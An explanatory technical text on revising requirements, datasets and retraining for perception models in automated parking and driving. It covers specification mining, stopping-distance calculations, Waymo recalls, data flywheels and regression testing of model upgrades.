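Specification mining derives rules from recorded behaviour instead of text. Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues (2023) introduced HyTeM, the mining tool used in the parking project, in *Mining Hyperproperties using Temporal Logics*. The user supplies a set of traces and a grammar that lists the variables and logical operators a rule may contain.

HyTeM draws a random candidate rule from the grammar and checks it against the traces. If the traces violate the rule, HyTeM changes part of it and checks again. It always keeps a change that improves the fit and sometimes keeps one that worsens it, so the search does not get stuck. The published experiments limited the search to 500 attempts. Once a rule fits, HyTeM tightens any numbers in it by repeatedly dividing the range of possible values, until a slightly stricter number would no longer fit the traces.

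Nesterini (2025), in *Specification Mining for Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes a trial on a simulated car park, separate from DENSO's simulation. A pedestrian walks out from behind a parked car, and the approaching car brakes as hard as it can once its detector recognises the pedestrian. Over 185 runs, the researchers varied the car's target speed between 5.55 and 11.11 m/s. One of the rules that HyTeM found was

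G(v < 12.75),

where v is the car's speed in metres per second and G means "at every moment". In words, the car always stayed below 12.75 m/s, or about 46 km/h. The number is somewhat loose because the researchers let the search stop early.

This describes the runs correctly but is a poor requirement for a car park, because the limit comes from the speeds the researchers chose. HyTeM had no information about speed limits or injuries. HyTeM also treats every trace as acceptable behaviour. If the car hits the pedestrian in even one run, HyTeM cannot produce a rule that forbids collisions, because that run would violate it.

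Some mined rules are poor even as descriptions. When the researchers left the form of the rule open, 28% of the rules from the car park also held for random data unrelated to the car, so those rules were probably too general to be useful. Another 5% failed on other runs of the same simulation. When the researchers restricted the grammar to one pattern, none of the rules held for the random data, but 12% failed on other runs. Nesterini concludes that a person has to inspect the results.

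People can apply some of their judgement at the start by labelling runs as safe or unsafe and mining a rule that separates them. Nesterini did this to build run-time monitors, in one case for a simulated car that follows another. One mined rule required that, from some point after the first 321 time steps, the camera image contain fewer than 38 black pixels. A higher count makes sense as a sign that the car is too close to something black, but the rule would probably be little help behind a white car. The rule is short enough for an engineer to read it and notice this limitation.

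Mined rules are perhaps most useful when they disagree with the written requirements. Suppose traces from the valet parking system produced the rule "speed never exceeds 5 m/s", although the ODD sets a limit of 2.8 m/s. An engineer looks up the fastest run and finds that the car gathered speed on a downhill ramp. Copying the mined rule into the ODD would permit speeds that the car reached only because of a fault. The team has to decide whether to repair the speed control or allow the higher speed, and if it allows the higher speed, it has to work out what else would change.

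### Working one change through

A car travelling at speed v covers a distance v·T during its reaction time T and then v²/(2a) while braking at deceleration a. The detector therefore has to find a pedestrian at a distance of at least

d = v·T + v²/(2a).

The table is based on a reaction time of 0.5 seconds between the camera image and the start of full braking, and a deceleration of 7 m/s². The last column adds the distance a pedestrian walks towards the car at 1.5 m/s before the car stops.

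| Speed | Reaction | Braking | Required distance | With approaching pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 m/s | 1.4 m | 0.6 m | 2.0 m | 3.3 m |
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 1.8 m | 4.3 m | 6.1 m |

When the speed rises by a factor of 1.8, the required distance rises by a factor of 2.2, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Missing a pedestrian 6 metres away doesn't break the requirement at 2.8 m/s, but it does at 5 m/s if the pedestrian is walking towards the car.

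If the detector may misjudge a position by up to 0.4 metres (another assumption), the required distance goes from 3.7 to 6.5 metres. Raising the speed limit would then mean changing at least the following:

- *Detector requirement.* The detector must find every pedestrian within 6.5 metres, instead of 3.7.
- *Braking requirement.* The brake must act when the time to collision falls below about 0.94 seconds, up from 0.77, before any allowance for position error. With the old threshold it would act too late even if the detector worked perfectly.
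- *Dataset requirement.* The training and test data need labelled pedestrians between 3.7 and 6.5 metres away, including partly hidden ones, in images recorded at up to 5 m/s, since faster movement blurs the image.
- *Tests.* The team needs a new slice for pedestrians in that band of distances, simulated scenarios at up to 5 m/s, and a measurement of the reaction time on the car's own computer. It also has to test the brakes on the steepest ramp. A 15% downhill slope takes about 1.5 m/s² off the deceleration, which lengthens the 4.3 metres to about 4.8.

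Putting in numbers also shows that the planner needs a separate, smaller distance than the detector. Esen and Liao use one symbol for both the distance within which the detector must find pedestrians and the distance that the planned path must keep from obstacles. The ODD allows lanes as narrow as 3 metres. In such a lane between two rows of parked cars, no path stays even 2 metres from both rows, let alone 6.5. The contradiction existed at the old speed too, but nobody could see it while the distance was a symbol.

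A better detector also cannot find a pedestrian who is completely hidden. If people can step out from between parked cars 3 metres ahead, the formula gives a maximum speed of about 3.9 m/s with any detector. In addition, 5 m/s is 18 km/h, which is above the 10 km/h (2.8 m/s) that Esen and Liao give as the speed limit for parking areas in many European countries. The sensible outcome is probably to repair the speed control and keep the 2.8 m/s limit. If the site's rules permit it, the team might allow 5 m/s on ramps with no parking bays and keep 2.8 m/s everywhere else.

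### From a perception requirement to a dataset requirement

A safety requirement such as "find every pedestrian within 6.5 metres" does not specify what data to collect. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, propose a method based on ISO/PAS 8800 for working this out. They map each safety requirement and each part of the ODD to dataset requirements, then check the dataset for properties such as completeness, independence and traceability. The paper does not study what companies do in practice.

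The team turns each condition in the requirement and the ODD into categories that a person or a program can label. Distance becomes two bands, up to 3.7 metres and from 3.7 to 6.5 metres. Visibility becomes "fully visible" or "partly hidden". Lighting has three categories if the ODD includes daylight, dusk and artificial light. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations, and the dataset needs enough pedestrians in each. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a system that has to work at night but has no night images in its dataset. They also mention a shortage of close obstacles, which is a likely weakness here because people a metre or two from the car often extend beyond the edge of the image.

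The number of pedestrians needed depends on the required reliability. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians in one combination of conditions, the team needs about 300 test cases with no misses. Twelve combinations need about 3,600 cases. Adding another condition with three values, such as clothing colour, would triple that number, so teams have to choose conditions that plausibly affect detection.

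The 300 cases also have to be different pedestrians in different places. Thirty consecutive frames of one person are close to one case. Abbaspour and colleagues say data are not independent when neighbouring video frames end up in both the training and the test data, or when all the data come from the same streets. They cite research on models that predict road maps from sensor data. Two public datasets contained the same locations in their training and test portions, and the models' scores dropped significantly when the researchers separated the locations.

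A dataset requirement is also out of date if the document it is based on is out of date. If the ODD still gives 2.8 m/s after the cars have begun to drive at 5 m/s, a data team that follows it will collect pedestrians at the wrong distances and still meet its targets. Similarly, a run-time monitor that still uses the old distance will ignore a missed pedestrian 5 metres ahead. Whoever changes the speed limit also has to change the dataset requirement and the monitor's settings.

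### Narrowing the ODD first: two Waymo recalls

Collecting data and retraining can take weeks or months, and in the meantime the cars are on the road. In 2026 Waymo twice restricted where its cars could drive while it worked on a lasting fix.

On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict its service at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later its safety board decided on a recall, which covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report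 on 6 May.

The Waymo car had detected the water but responded to it wrongly, so retraining it to recognise water would not have fixed the problem. The report describes the defect as slowing but not stopping, and it gives no cause, so outsiders cannot tell whether the software broke a requirement to stop or no such requirement existed. A lasting fix requires deciding what the car should do when it cannot judge the depth. Waymo could keep its cars away from likely floods before deciding that.

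The other recall followed 13 incidents in which Waymo cars entered construction zones on freeways. According to the trade site SelfDrivingCars360, which draws on Waymo's filing, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix, and seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane on 18 May. Waymo told the regulator that the cars may have failed to recognise the zones or may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, so, as with the flood, the detector may not have been the only problem.

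In response, Waymo immediately restricted freeway driving but kept operating on ordinary streets, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). But the Bay Area incidents came a month after the ones in Phoenix, so any precautions Waymo took in April did not prevent them. A restriction protects people only once the company has recognised the pattern and applied the restriction everywhere the pattern might recur.

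Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, 38 days after the Bay Area incidents. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes new software that recognises freeway construction zones better, gives them more suitable priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. The company also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones and to let remote staff help a car that enters one.

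Both restrictions were broad. Waymo kept cars off roads that might flood as well as roads that had flooded, and it stopped freeway driving even where there was no construction. A broad limit is easier to enforce and does not depend on the ability that has just failed. But it can move risk elsewhere. A passenger who can't take the freeway may travel on city streets, where there are more pedestrians and junctions. A team that narrows the ODD should check how the remaining trips will change.

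### Requirements weakened to fit the model

A team that can rewrite its requirements can also lower them until the existing model passes. This is a serious objection to the whole process, because lowering a requirement takes much less work than retraining a detector, and the records show a passed test either way.

Suppose a detector must find 99% of pedestrians at dusk but finds only 97%. If the team lowers the requirement to 97%, the detector passes, but the cars still drive at dusk and miss three in every hundred pedestrians. If the team stops the cars from driving at dusk, those misses no longer happen. But if the team only excludes dusk from the documented conditions of use and nothing stops the cars from driving then, the 97% detector stays in use at dusk, just as it would under the lower requirement.

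Some requirements deserve to be relaxed. For example, there is little reason to require a car that can stop within 2 metres to detect pedestrians 50 metres away. Whether a relaxation is justified depends on where the new number comes from. The detection distance above depends on speed, reaction time and braking, not on how well the present detector scores, so a team cannot justify a shorter distance by pointing to a weak detector. The team could still shorten the distance by choosing favourable inputs. Assuming a reaction time of 0.3 seconds instead of 0.5 cuts the required distance at 5 m/s from 4.3 to 3.3 metres. Unless engineers have measured 0.3 seconds on the car, this change weakens the requirement rather than improving it.

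Several precautions make it harder to weaken the requirements. The safety goal, such as no collisions with pedestrians while the car is moving, should stay fixed while the team revises the requirements below it. Someone who is not responsible for the model's schedule should approve each change, including any rule produced by specification mining. The team can also keep running the old test and report its result beside the new one, so that a reviewer can see whether the detector improved or only the pass mark changed. A temporary restriction needs a named owner and a stated condition for lifting it, or the team may lift it under commercial pressure before the fix is ready.

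A regulator can press a company for a lasting remedy. In the flood recall, NHTSA (2026) treated the narrower conditions as an interim remedy and required Waymo to describe the lasting one in an amended report. But NHTSA could follow up only because there had been an incident and a recall. If a team lowers a threshold before any car is on the road, the only trace may be an earlier version of the requirements document.

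## Changing the training data and the model

After settling the requirement, the team has to build a detector that meets it. Suppose the valet parking system's requirements now cover animals, but its training data contain hardly any. The team needs images of animals, correct labels for them, and a way to train on them without making the detector worse at what it already detects. The team can also change the training objective or edit the network's weights. Each approach produces a candidate model, which the team has to compare with the old one before release.

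### Preparing the new data

The team starts from the dataset requirement, which might list large and small animals in each distance range and each kind of lighting. Abbaspour and colleagues describe three ways to obtain images: recording real scenes, generating scenes in a simulator, and altering existing images, such as by rotating them or changing their brightness. Darkening daylight images may help a detector that fails at dusk, but it can't supply a missing scene, such as a cow in a car park. Recording real cows near a moving car is slow and hard to repeat safely. The team would probably simulate most of the scenes, record some real ones, and reserve many of those for testing.

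Next, people or programs draw a box around each object and name it. Abbaspour and colleagues report that automatic outlining tools reduce the manual work by about a third, with nearly the same accuracy. The remaining errors are hard to predict, so human reviewers find them slowly. Abbaspour and colleagues use other pretrained models in their pipeline to find labels that look wrong.

The old images also need checking, because training treats any unlabelled animal in them as background. If one in 500 of 200,000 old images contains such an animal, 400 images train the detector to ignore animals, while 2,000 new images train it to detect them. The team could run a first version of the new detector over the old images and have people check every animal it reports.

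*DriveFoundry* (2026), the carmaker Xiaomi EV's account of its own development loop, includes a rule for such corrections. If D is the dataset, ΔD the new and corrected labels, and θ the model's weights, each round performs two updates:

D_next = Merge(D, ΔD)

θ_next = Update(θ; ΔD ∪ Replay(D))

Merging adds the new records and replaces the labels that reviewers have corrected. Replay samples earlier data to preserve the model's existing abilities, but leaves out every replaced label. Otherwise, the model would train on both the right and the wrong label for the same data in the same round.

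Before training, the team divides the new data into a training set, a development set for comparing versions, and a test set that it uses only for the final check. Near-duplicates across these sets would inflate the scores. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a method that finds them by comparing perceptual hashes, which are short codes that are similar for similar images. With simulated data, the team also needs to keep objects used in training out of the test set, because the same digital cow can appear in many scenes, and a detector that has learned to recognise that one cow would pass a test that uses it again.

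### Fine-tuning or full retraining

Fine-tuning continues training from the old weights, usually for a short time. *Learning on the Fly* (2026), a study of object detectors for indoor drones, compares several versions of fine-tuning as new object classes arrive one at a time. Naive fine-tuning uses only the new images. Experience replay adds a fixed number of old ones, chosen at random. A more selective version runs the current model on the old images and favours those in which it now finds fewer objects than before. Joint training, which uses all the data at once, is the study's upper limit.

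In *Focus, Align, and Sustain* (2026), a detector that learned new classes by naive fine-tuning forgot the old ones completely. A detector trained with the paper's full method, which includes replaying representative old examples, lost only 1.1 points of average precision (a standard detection score) on the old classes. The fruit detector described earlier kept its old score, so the damage varies widely between cases.

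A team that uses replay has to choose what share of the training examples are new. If it pooled 2,000 new images with 200,000 old ones, about 1% of the examples would be new, and the detector might learn little about animals. If it raised the share to 20%, each new image would appear 25 times as often as each old one, and the detector might memorise those particular animals. A larger share therefore works best with a larger and more varied set of new images.

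Full retraining starts from fresh weights or a general-purpose pretrained network and uses the old and new data together, so the detector does not have to retain earlier learning while it learns from the new data. But *PRUNE* (2025) points out that retraining can be very expensive and that chance affects the result. Different starting weights or a different image order will produce a somewhat different detector from the same data, so some regressions may be unrelated to the animals. Fine-tuning with replay is usually the sensible choice for an urgent repair. After several such repairs, a full retraining on all the accumulated data would show whether the successive patches have made the detector worse.

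### Editing the weights directly

Some methods change a small part of the network and leave the rest alone. The Fujitsu team, whose car classifier showed how hard regressions are to avoid, searched for new values of a few dozen to a few hundred weights. Leaving out terms for the size of the errors, Nakagawa and colleagues scored each attempt as

(repaired images / failed images) + α × (images still correct / sampled correct images).

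A larger α gives more weight to avoiding regressions. With α = 6 and a sample of 500 correct images, the penalty for one regression is 6/500 = 0.012. When the team doubled the sample to 1,000, the number of regressions rose, although one would expect a larger sample to protect more images. Nakagawa and colleagues think this happened because the penalty for each regression had halved. The score also counts every repair equally, so the search favours failures that are easy to fix. In pedestrian detection, it could fix ten failures to detect people in clear view before one failure to detect a person in a wheelchair behind a pillar.

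*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 repair methods on five image classifiers. Methods that retrained or fine-tuned the whole model raised accuracy by an average of 0.17%. Those that changed chosen layers lowered it by 0.50%, and those that changed individual neurons lowered it by 1.01%. All the methods were less effective on larger networks. None achieved the best repairs while also improving accuracy and preserving robustness, fairness and the old model's correct answers.

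One of the more successful methods, HUDD, groups the failures by the network's internal activity, picks out typical cases from each group, and retrains on similar images. On one dataset it raised accuracy by 5%. This supports grouping findings before collecting data, though You and colleagues did not test detectors. They also cite interviews in which practitioners said they avoid repair methods partly because researchers had sometimes used part of the test data to make the repair.

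Direct editing works much better when the correct weights once existed. A detector can fail because someone converted it wrongly for the car's computer, for example by reversing the colour channels or writing box coordinates in the wrong order. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) planted such faults in vision models and gave the models to an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The agent could read the weights and run the model a limited number of times. In most rounds it did not know whether the model had a fault.

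The agent repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and left all 21 sound models alone. A model counted as repaired if it recovered at least 80% of its lost score. For known kinds of fault, a simple script did almost as well, repairing 30 of 48 models while the agent repaired 33. On five kinds of fault that the script did not cover, the agent repaired all 15 models and the script repaired four. So an agent is mainly useful when nobody knows what went wrong. If the original model is available, comparing the faulty model with it is more reliable than using the agent or the script.

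None of this would enable the parking detector to recognize cows. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which editing removed an obstacle from a model but could not add an ability it lacked. Another kind of repair attaches a small patch network that corrects the output for certain inputs. Some patches have mathematical guarantees, which matter for reusing earlier safety evidence.

### The parking project's safety-aware loss

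A detector may also fail because training optimizes the wrong quantity. Training reduces the loss, which measures how far the detector's output is from the labels. The usual measure for comparing two boxes is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover together.

Suppose a pedestrian's true box has an area of 1. Detector A's box covers 80% of the true box and nothing else, so its IoU is 0.8. Detector B's box has an area of 1.25 and covers the whole true box plus some empty space, so its IoU is 1/1.25, also 0.8. But with detector A, the car may treat the uncovered fifth of the pedestrian's box as free space.

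Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, addressed this for the valet parking system. They required each box to cover the whole object as seen from the car, and to be no farther away than the object. To measure coverage they used intersection over ground truth (IoGT), the shared area divided by the area of the true box. A scores 0.8 and B scores 1. For training they used volumes instead of areas and combined the two aims in one loss:

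L = λ(1 − IoGT) + (1 − λ)L_acc,

where L_acc is an ordinary accuracy loss. They set λ to 0.2. The safety term then adds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to A's loss and nothing to B's.

They kept the accuracy term because, without it, a detector could satisfy the safety requirement by reporting every object as directly in front of the car, and the car would never move. They fine-tuned an existing camera-based detector, FCOS3D, for ten passes through simulated parking images, once with the new loss and once with the ordinary one. The new loss produced about as many accurate detections as the ordinary loss and far fewer unsafe ones.

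This change needs no new images, and it builds into training a requirement the project had already written, that detected pedestrians have a "sufficiently large dimension". Its effect is narrow because the measure assumes that each real object has a matching detection and that the labels are perfect. It improves the box around a pedestrian the detector has found, but does not help with an animal that nobody labelled. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they looked at single images and did not show that the car as a whole became safer. A simpler alternative is to enlarge every box by a fixed margin after detection, which leaves the weights unchanged but may block narrow lanes.

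If a small pedestrian occupies only a few pixels after the network has shrunk the image, more examples may not help, and the team might need to change the architecture to one that works at higher resolution. The team would have to train the new network from scratch, and it may run more slowly. For the parking car in the earlier calculation, an extra 0.1 seconds of delay at 2.8 m/s adds 28 centimetres to the stopping distance.

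### A data flywheel with inserted pedestrians

Engineers often use the term "data flywheel" for a repeated cycle of finding failures, correcting or adding data, and retraining. DENSO described such a cycle for the parking detector but did not report a retrained version. Luo, Sheng and colleagues ran five rounds of one and published the results of each in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

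Their models are not bare detectors. Each takes camera images and produces a planned path for the next few seconds, so a failure may come from perception, from planning or from both. Two of them, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, are vision-language-action models, which build on networks that already process images and text. The third, LAW, is a planner without a language model. The main task was to deal with a pedestrian who walks out from behind a parked vehicle. The available recordings contained no such events, and a team without a large fleet could not wait for them to happen, so Luo and colleagues built them:

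1. They turned 140 recorded street scenes from the nuScenes dataset into editable three-dimensional reconstructions. They used 100 for training, 20 for development and 20 for a sealed test set.
2. They inserted a parked vehicle and a pedestrian who emerges from behind it at a chosen moment.
3. They made a paired control scene with the same parked vehicle and no pedestrian.
4. A rule-based driver handled both scenes. It slowed to 4 m/s before the parked vehicle in each, and braked for the pedestrian after a reaction time of 0.5 seconds.
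5. They trained each model to copy these paths, mixed with its original driving data, and tested it on the development scenes.

They graded difficulty by d, the time to collision in seconds when the pedestrian first becomes visible. The car is travelling at 4 m/s, so it is then 4d metres away. It covers 2 metres during the reaction time and has to stop 1 metre short of the pedestrian, which leaves 4d − 3 metres for braking. The required deceleration is therefore 4²/(2(4d − 3)), or 8/(4d − 3). This is a gentle 1.6 m/s² at d = 2 seconds and 5.7 m/s², close to an emergency stop, at d = 1.1 seconds.

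The team divided this range into four bins and measured the failure rate in each. These rates form the failure map, which determines how many scenes of each kind to generate next. If m(b) is the failure rate in bin b, that bin's share of the new scenes is

q(b) = max(m(b), 0.05) / Σ max(m(b′), 0.05),

where the sum runs over all the bins. Suppose the failure rates are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The floor raises the last to 0.05, the total is 1.05, and 400 new scenes divide into about 229, 114, 38 and 19. Without the floor, the fourth bin would get no new scenes, and the model might lose an ability that it had just shown.

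After each round, they kept the new version only if it beat the previous one on the development scenes. It also had to avoid excessive braking in the control scenes, stay stopped while a pedestrian was in the way, and keep its error on the original driving data within 10% of the starting value. When they accepted every new version in a trial with ReCogDrive, a fourth round lowered the collision-free rate on the sealed test set from 0.751 to 0.701.

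### What the models learned

The collision-free rate is the proportion of planned paths that do not hit the pedestrian, measured at several moments around the time the pedestrian appears. The table gives results on the sealed test set before the first round and after the fifth.

| Measure | AutoVLA | ReCogDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-free rate | 0.261 → 0.579 | 0.390 → 0.765 |
| Slows before the parked vehicle | 0.100 → 0.575 | 0.297 → 0.631 |
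| Shortens its plan when the pedestrian appears | 0.090 → 0.115 | 0.045 → 0.185 |
| Progress in control scenes | 0.751 → 0.914 | 0.884 → 0.733 |
| Change in error on original driving data | −13.2% | +3.1% |

The improvement in the collision-free rate is too large to be due to sampling chance. The sealed test has 200 events but only 20 street scenes, so Luo and colleagues resampled whole scenes to calculate their 95% intervals. For the final rates, these are 0.543 to 0.617 for AutoVLA and 0.724 to 0.805 for ReCogDrive. Most of the gain came in the early rounds. AutoVLA had reached 0.519 after two rounds, and its fifth round added almost nothing.

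The second and third rows show that both models mainly learned to slow down near parked vehicles. They still rarely changed their plans when a pedestrian came into view. Slowing near places where someone may be hidden is correct, as the earlier speed calculation showed. But a team that looked only at collisions could close the finding even though the models still responded weakly to visible pedestrians.

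The training needed the control scenes. When the team left them out, ReCogDrive learned to brake indiscriminately. Its collision-free rate rose from 0.751 to 0.944, far above the 0.765 that the model reached after five full rounds, but its progress in scenes without a pedestrian fell from 0.669 to 0.224, and it responded even less to the appearance of a pedestrian. The rate of unnecessary braking rose only to 0.050, within the team's acceptance limit of 0.10, so the model would have been accepted if the team had checked only that rate and not progress.

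LAW had the same problem from the start. It hardly moved, so its collision-free rate was 0.967. After five rounds the rate had fallen to 0.791, but the model now drove through the control scenes normally.

The failure map also helped. In a comparison on ReCogDrive with equal amounts of training, dividing new scenes evenly among the bins gave a collision-free rate of 0.691, using the first failure map throughout gave 0.723, and updating the map each round gave 0.751. The 95% interval for the 0.751 result is 0.715 to 0.787, which includes 0.723 but not 0.691, so the benefit of updating the map is less certain than the benefit of directing data towards failures.

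### From fixed scenes to driving

All of these rates come from open-loop tests, in which the program shows a model a fixed series of scenes and checks the path it proposes. The model's choices do not affect what it sees next. In a closed-loop test, the model drives the car, so a slightly late response puts the car in a position that makes the next decision harder.

The version of AutoVLA with the better open-loop score drove much worse in closed loop. It hit the pedestrian in 74.9% of 163 simulated drives, compared with 35.6% for the original version. It had been trained on scenes along the expert's path, with the car already slowing correctly, so it had probably learned little about recovering from its own mistakes.

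Luo and colleagues then let each model drive in the simulator and recorded what the expert would have done from every position the model reached. After two rounds of training on these corrections, AutoVLA's collision rate was 12.3%. ReCogDrive had not shown AutoVLA's earlier reversal. Its collision rate fell from 43.6% to 9.8% after open-loop training, and to 4.9% after closed-loop training.

They also put three versions of ReCogDrive in a full-size van on a closed track and pulled a child-sized dummy out from behind a parked vehicle. The original version passed safely in one of five trials, the open-loop version in four, and the closed-loop version in two. The closed-loop version had performed best in the simulator. Five trials per version are very few. If the original and open-loop versions were equally good, a gap this large in this direction would still occur about one time in ten. The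 trials suggest only that the simulator's ranking may not hold on a real vehicle.

### How such loops go wrong

Forgetting is the easiest of the failures to measure. In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues ran four rounds on ReCogDrive with different proportions of original driving data.

| Original data in the mix | Collision-free rate | Rise in error on original data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.796 | 41.3% |
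| 50% | 0.767 | 4.3% |
| 67% | 0.744 | 4.6% |
| 80% | 0.751 | 5.4% |

A team that tracked only the new ability would choose the first row. Using old data for half of the training mix removed most of the damage, and larger shares gave no clear further benefit. Preserving an old ability can also slow learning of the next one. When AutoVLA learned to stop at stop signs after its pedestrian training, it succeeded at a rate of 0.599, compared with 0.897 for a copy trained from the original model. The pedestrian-trained model kept its pedestrian ability almost intact, at 0.569 compared with 0.579. These figures are rough because the stop-sign test had only ten independent approaches.

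Another danger is that the new data cover only the failures that the monitor detects. Suppose the team retrains on the 80 of 100 critical errors that the monitor caught in the earlier example, and eliminates 90% of that kind of error with no effect on the other 20. Total errors fall from 100 to 28, a 72% improvement, but real alarms fall from 80 to 8, which suggests a 90% improvement. The monitor now catches 8 of the 28 remaining errors, or 29%, down from 80%. As retraining removes more of the errors that the monitor can detect, the team can rely on the monitor less. The team therefore also needs findings from other sources, such as random samples and outside reports, and needs to measure the monitor's performance again after each change.

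Quality checks can skew the data in the same way. Luo and colleagues discarded a generated scene if an off-the-shelf detector failed to recognise the inserted pedestrian as a person. This removes badly rendered pedestrians, but probably also some well-rendered ones who are hard to see, and those may be the examples a perception team most needs. Dropping all the validity checks raised the collision-free rate to 0.804, but mainly because the model drove more cautiously everywhere. A person could review a sample of the discarded scenes and restore the valid ones.

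Label errors can repeat from one round to the next when a model labels its own training data. These pseudo-labels are often used to fill in old classes that nobody has marked in the new images. If the detector misses a half-hidden pedestrian, the pseudo-labels omit that pedestrian, and training reinforces the mistake. *Breaking the Model Forgetting Cycle in Long-Incremental 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes how forgetting adds to this problem. Training on new classes weakens the detector on the old ones, so it produces worse labels, which weaken it further. If people checked a fixed sample of pseudo-labels in every round, they could see whether the error rate was rising.

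Synthetic data may also fail to transfer to real cameras. After its training, LAW braked unnecessarily in 0.6% of cases in the simulated control scenes, but in 100% of cases on images recorded from the van's cameras. The original LAW did the same on those recordings, so the training had fixed the fault only in the simulator. AutoVLA braked unnecessarily in 1.3% of cases in simulation and 12.8% on the recordings. The precaution for the parking detector is to test it on real animals, including some at the distances and in the lighting that the simulator was supposed to cover.

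### Loops built on large fleets

Companies with thousands of cars can collect real examples of events that smaller teams have to simulate. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, Tesla had gathered more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026. They describe a loop at Waymo in which a model called the Critic flags poor driving in a record of more than 100 million autonomous miles. Waymo then recreates those cases in a simulator and uses them for further training.

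Waymo's search for unusual scenes, described earlier, kept about 2,000 of 6.4 million miles. At that rate, a team with 100 million miles of recordings would find about 31,000 miles of such scenes, while a team with 10,000 miles would find about three miles. That difference explains why Luo and colleagues inserted their pedestrians and why the parking project relied on simulated images.

Xiaomi EV observes in *DriveFoundry* that ordinary fleet recordings cover normal driving well, but the failures that matter are concentrated in rare events. Its engineers therefore verify a failure first, then have an AI model draft corrected labels and experts revise them. They also use the same failures to improve the labelling system, which could stop a labelling error from recurring in the next batch of recordings.

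More driving data does not solve the monitor problem either. A Critic can flag only what it classifies as poor driving, so if it shares a blind spot with the driving model, more miles add more unflagged examples. Fleet mileage measures how much raw data a company has. To judge whether the company's retraining works, an outsider would need the failure rate for one kind of situation before and after it, plus the results on control scenes and the old tasks.

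## Checking that the new model is no worse than the old one

A retrained detector can miss fewer pedestrians than the old one and still miss some whom the old one found. Suppose a team tests both versions on the same 10,000 pedestrians. The old detector misses 200 and the new one misses 150. Comparing the results pedestrian by pedestrian gives four groups:

| | New detector finds | New detector misses |
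|---|---|---|
| Old detector finds | 9,740 | 60 |
| Old detector misses | 110 | 90 |

The new detector finds 110 pedestrians the old one missed, but it also has 60 regressions, pedestrians it misses but the old one found. Chance alone would rarely produce a split this uneven, so the average improvement is real. But the regressions may have something in common. Suppose the test includes 400 wheelchair users, of whom the old detector missed 10. If the new detector still misses those 10, and 40 of the 60 regressions are also wheelchair users, the miss rate for wheelchair users rises from 2.5% to 12.5% while the overall rate falls from 2% to 1.5%.

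### Measuring and reducing regressions

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, an early paper on this problem, Yan, Xiong and colleagues at Amazon (2020) defined the negative flip rate as the number of regressions divided by the number of test cases, which is 0.6% in the example above. They compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both classified 78.3% of images correctly, but they differed on 10.4% of images. If half of those differences were for the worse, replacing one with the other would cause regressions on 5.2% of images with no change in accuracy.

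The flip rate is hard to compare between models, because a model with few errors cannot have many regressions. Yan and colleagues therefore divide it by the rate one would expect if the two models' errors were unrelated:

relative flip rate = flip rate / ((1 − e_old) × e_new),

where e_old and e_new are the error rates. In the pedestrian example, unrelated errors would give 0.98 × 0.015 = 1.47%, or 147 regressions. The actual 60 are about 41% of that, so the two detectors share many of their mistakes, but far from all.

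Positive-congruent training adds a penalty to the loss when the new model's output differs from the old model's. The penalty is larger for training images that the old model got right, so training pushes the new model less strongly to copy the old one's mistakes. When the researchers retrained a network of the same design, the best version of the method cut regressions from 6.44% of test images to 2.35%, and the overall error rate hardly changed (30.29% without the penalty, 30.47% with it). Averaging the outputs of several networks cut regressions further, to 1.70%, but required 187 million parameters instead of 12 million. *ELODI* (2022) aimed for the same benefit with only as much computation at run time as one network needs.

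Regressions are harder to avoid when the new model also has to learn new classes, as the parking detector would with animals. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) added new classes to an image classifier and counted regressions on the old ones. Ordinary training caused regressions on 9.15% of images, variants of positive-congruent training on 7.2% to 8.1%, and their own method still on about 6%. Their method gives the new classes a fixed bonus during training and removes it afterwards, which forces the network to separate the old classes more clearly.

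These rates are for classifiers with many similar classes, and a pedestrian detector may do better. But none of the methods eliminated regressions, so a team that retrains has to decide how many it will accept and where.

### Finding no harm and ruling harm out

Many teams release a new model unless a statistical test finds that it is significantly worse than the old one. This rule is seriously flawed because a small test rarely detects a significant difference, so a team that collects less evidence is more likely to release a worse model.

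A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof the other way round. The team first sets ε, the largest loss it will accept. It then releases the model only if the data rule out a larger loss. Let d be the measured change in the detection rate (negative if the new model is worse) and s its standard error. At 95% confidence the two rules are:

- *No significant harm:* release if d + 1.645s ≥ −ε.
- *Non-inferiority:* release if d − 1.645s ≥ −ε.

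*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which the new model is truly 20 percentage points worse, the accepted loss is 5 points, and the standard error is 10 points. The first rule releases this model 56% of the time, and the second less than 0.1% of the time. With a quarter of the data, the standard error doubles to 20 points, and the first rule releases the model 81% of the time and the second 0.8%.

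The team has to derive the accepted loss, ε, from the application and set it before seeing the results. If the team chooses ε afterwards, it can always find a value that the model passes.

### How many cases a slice needs

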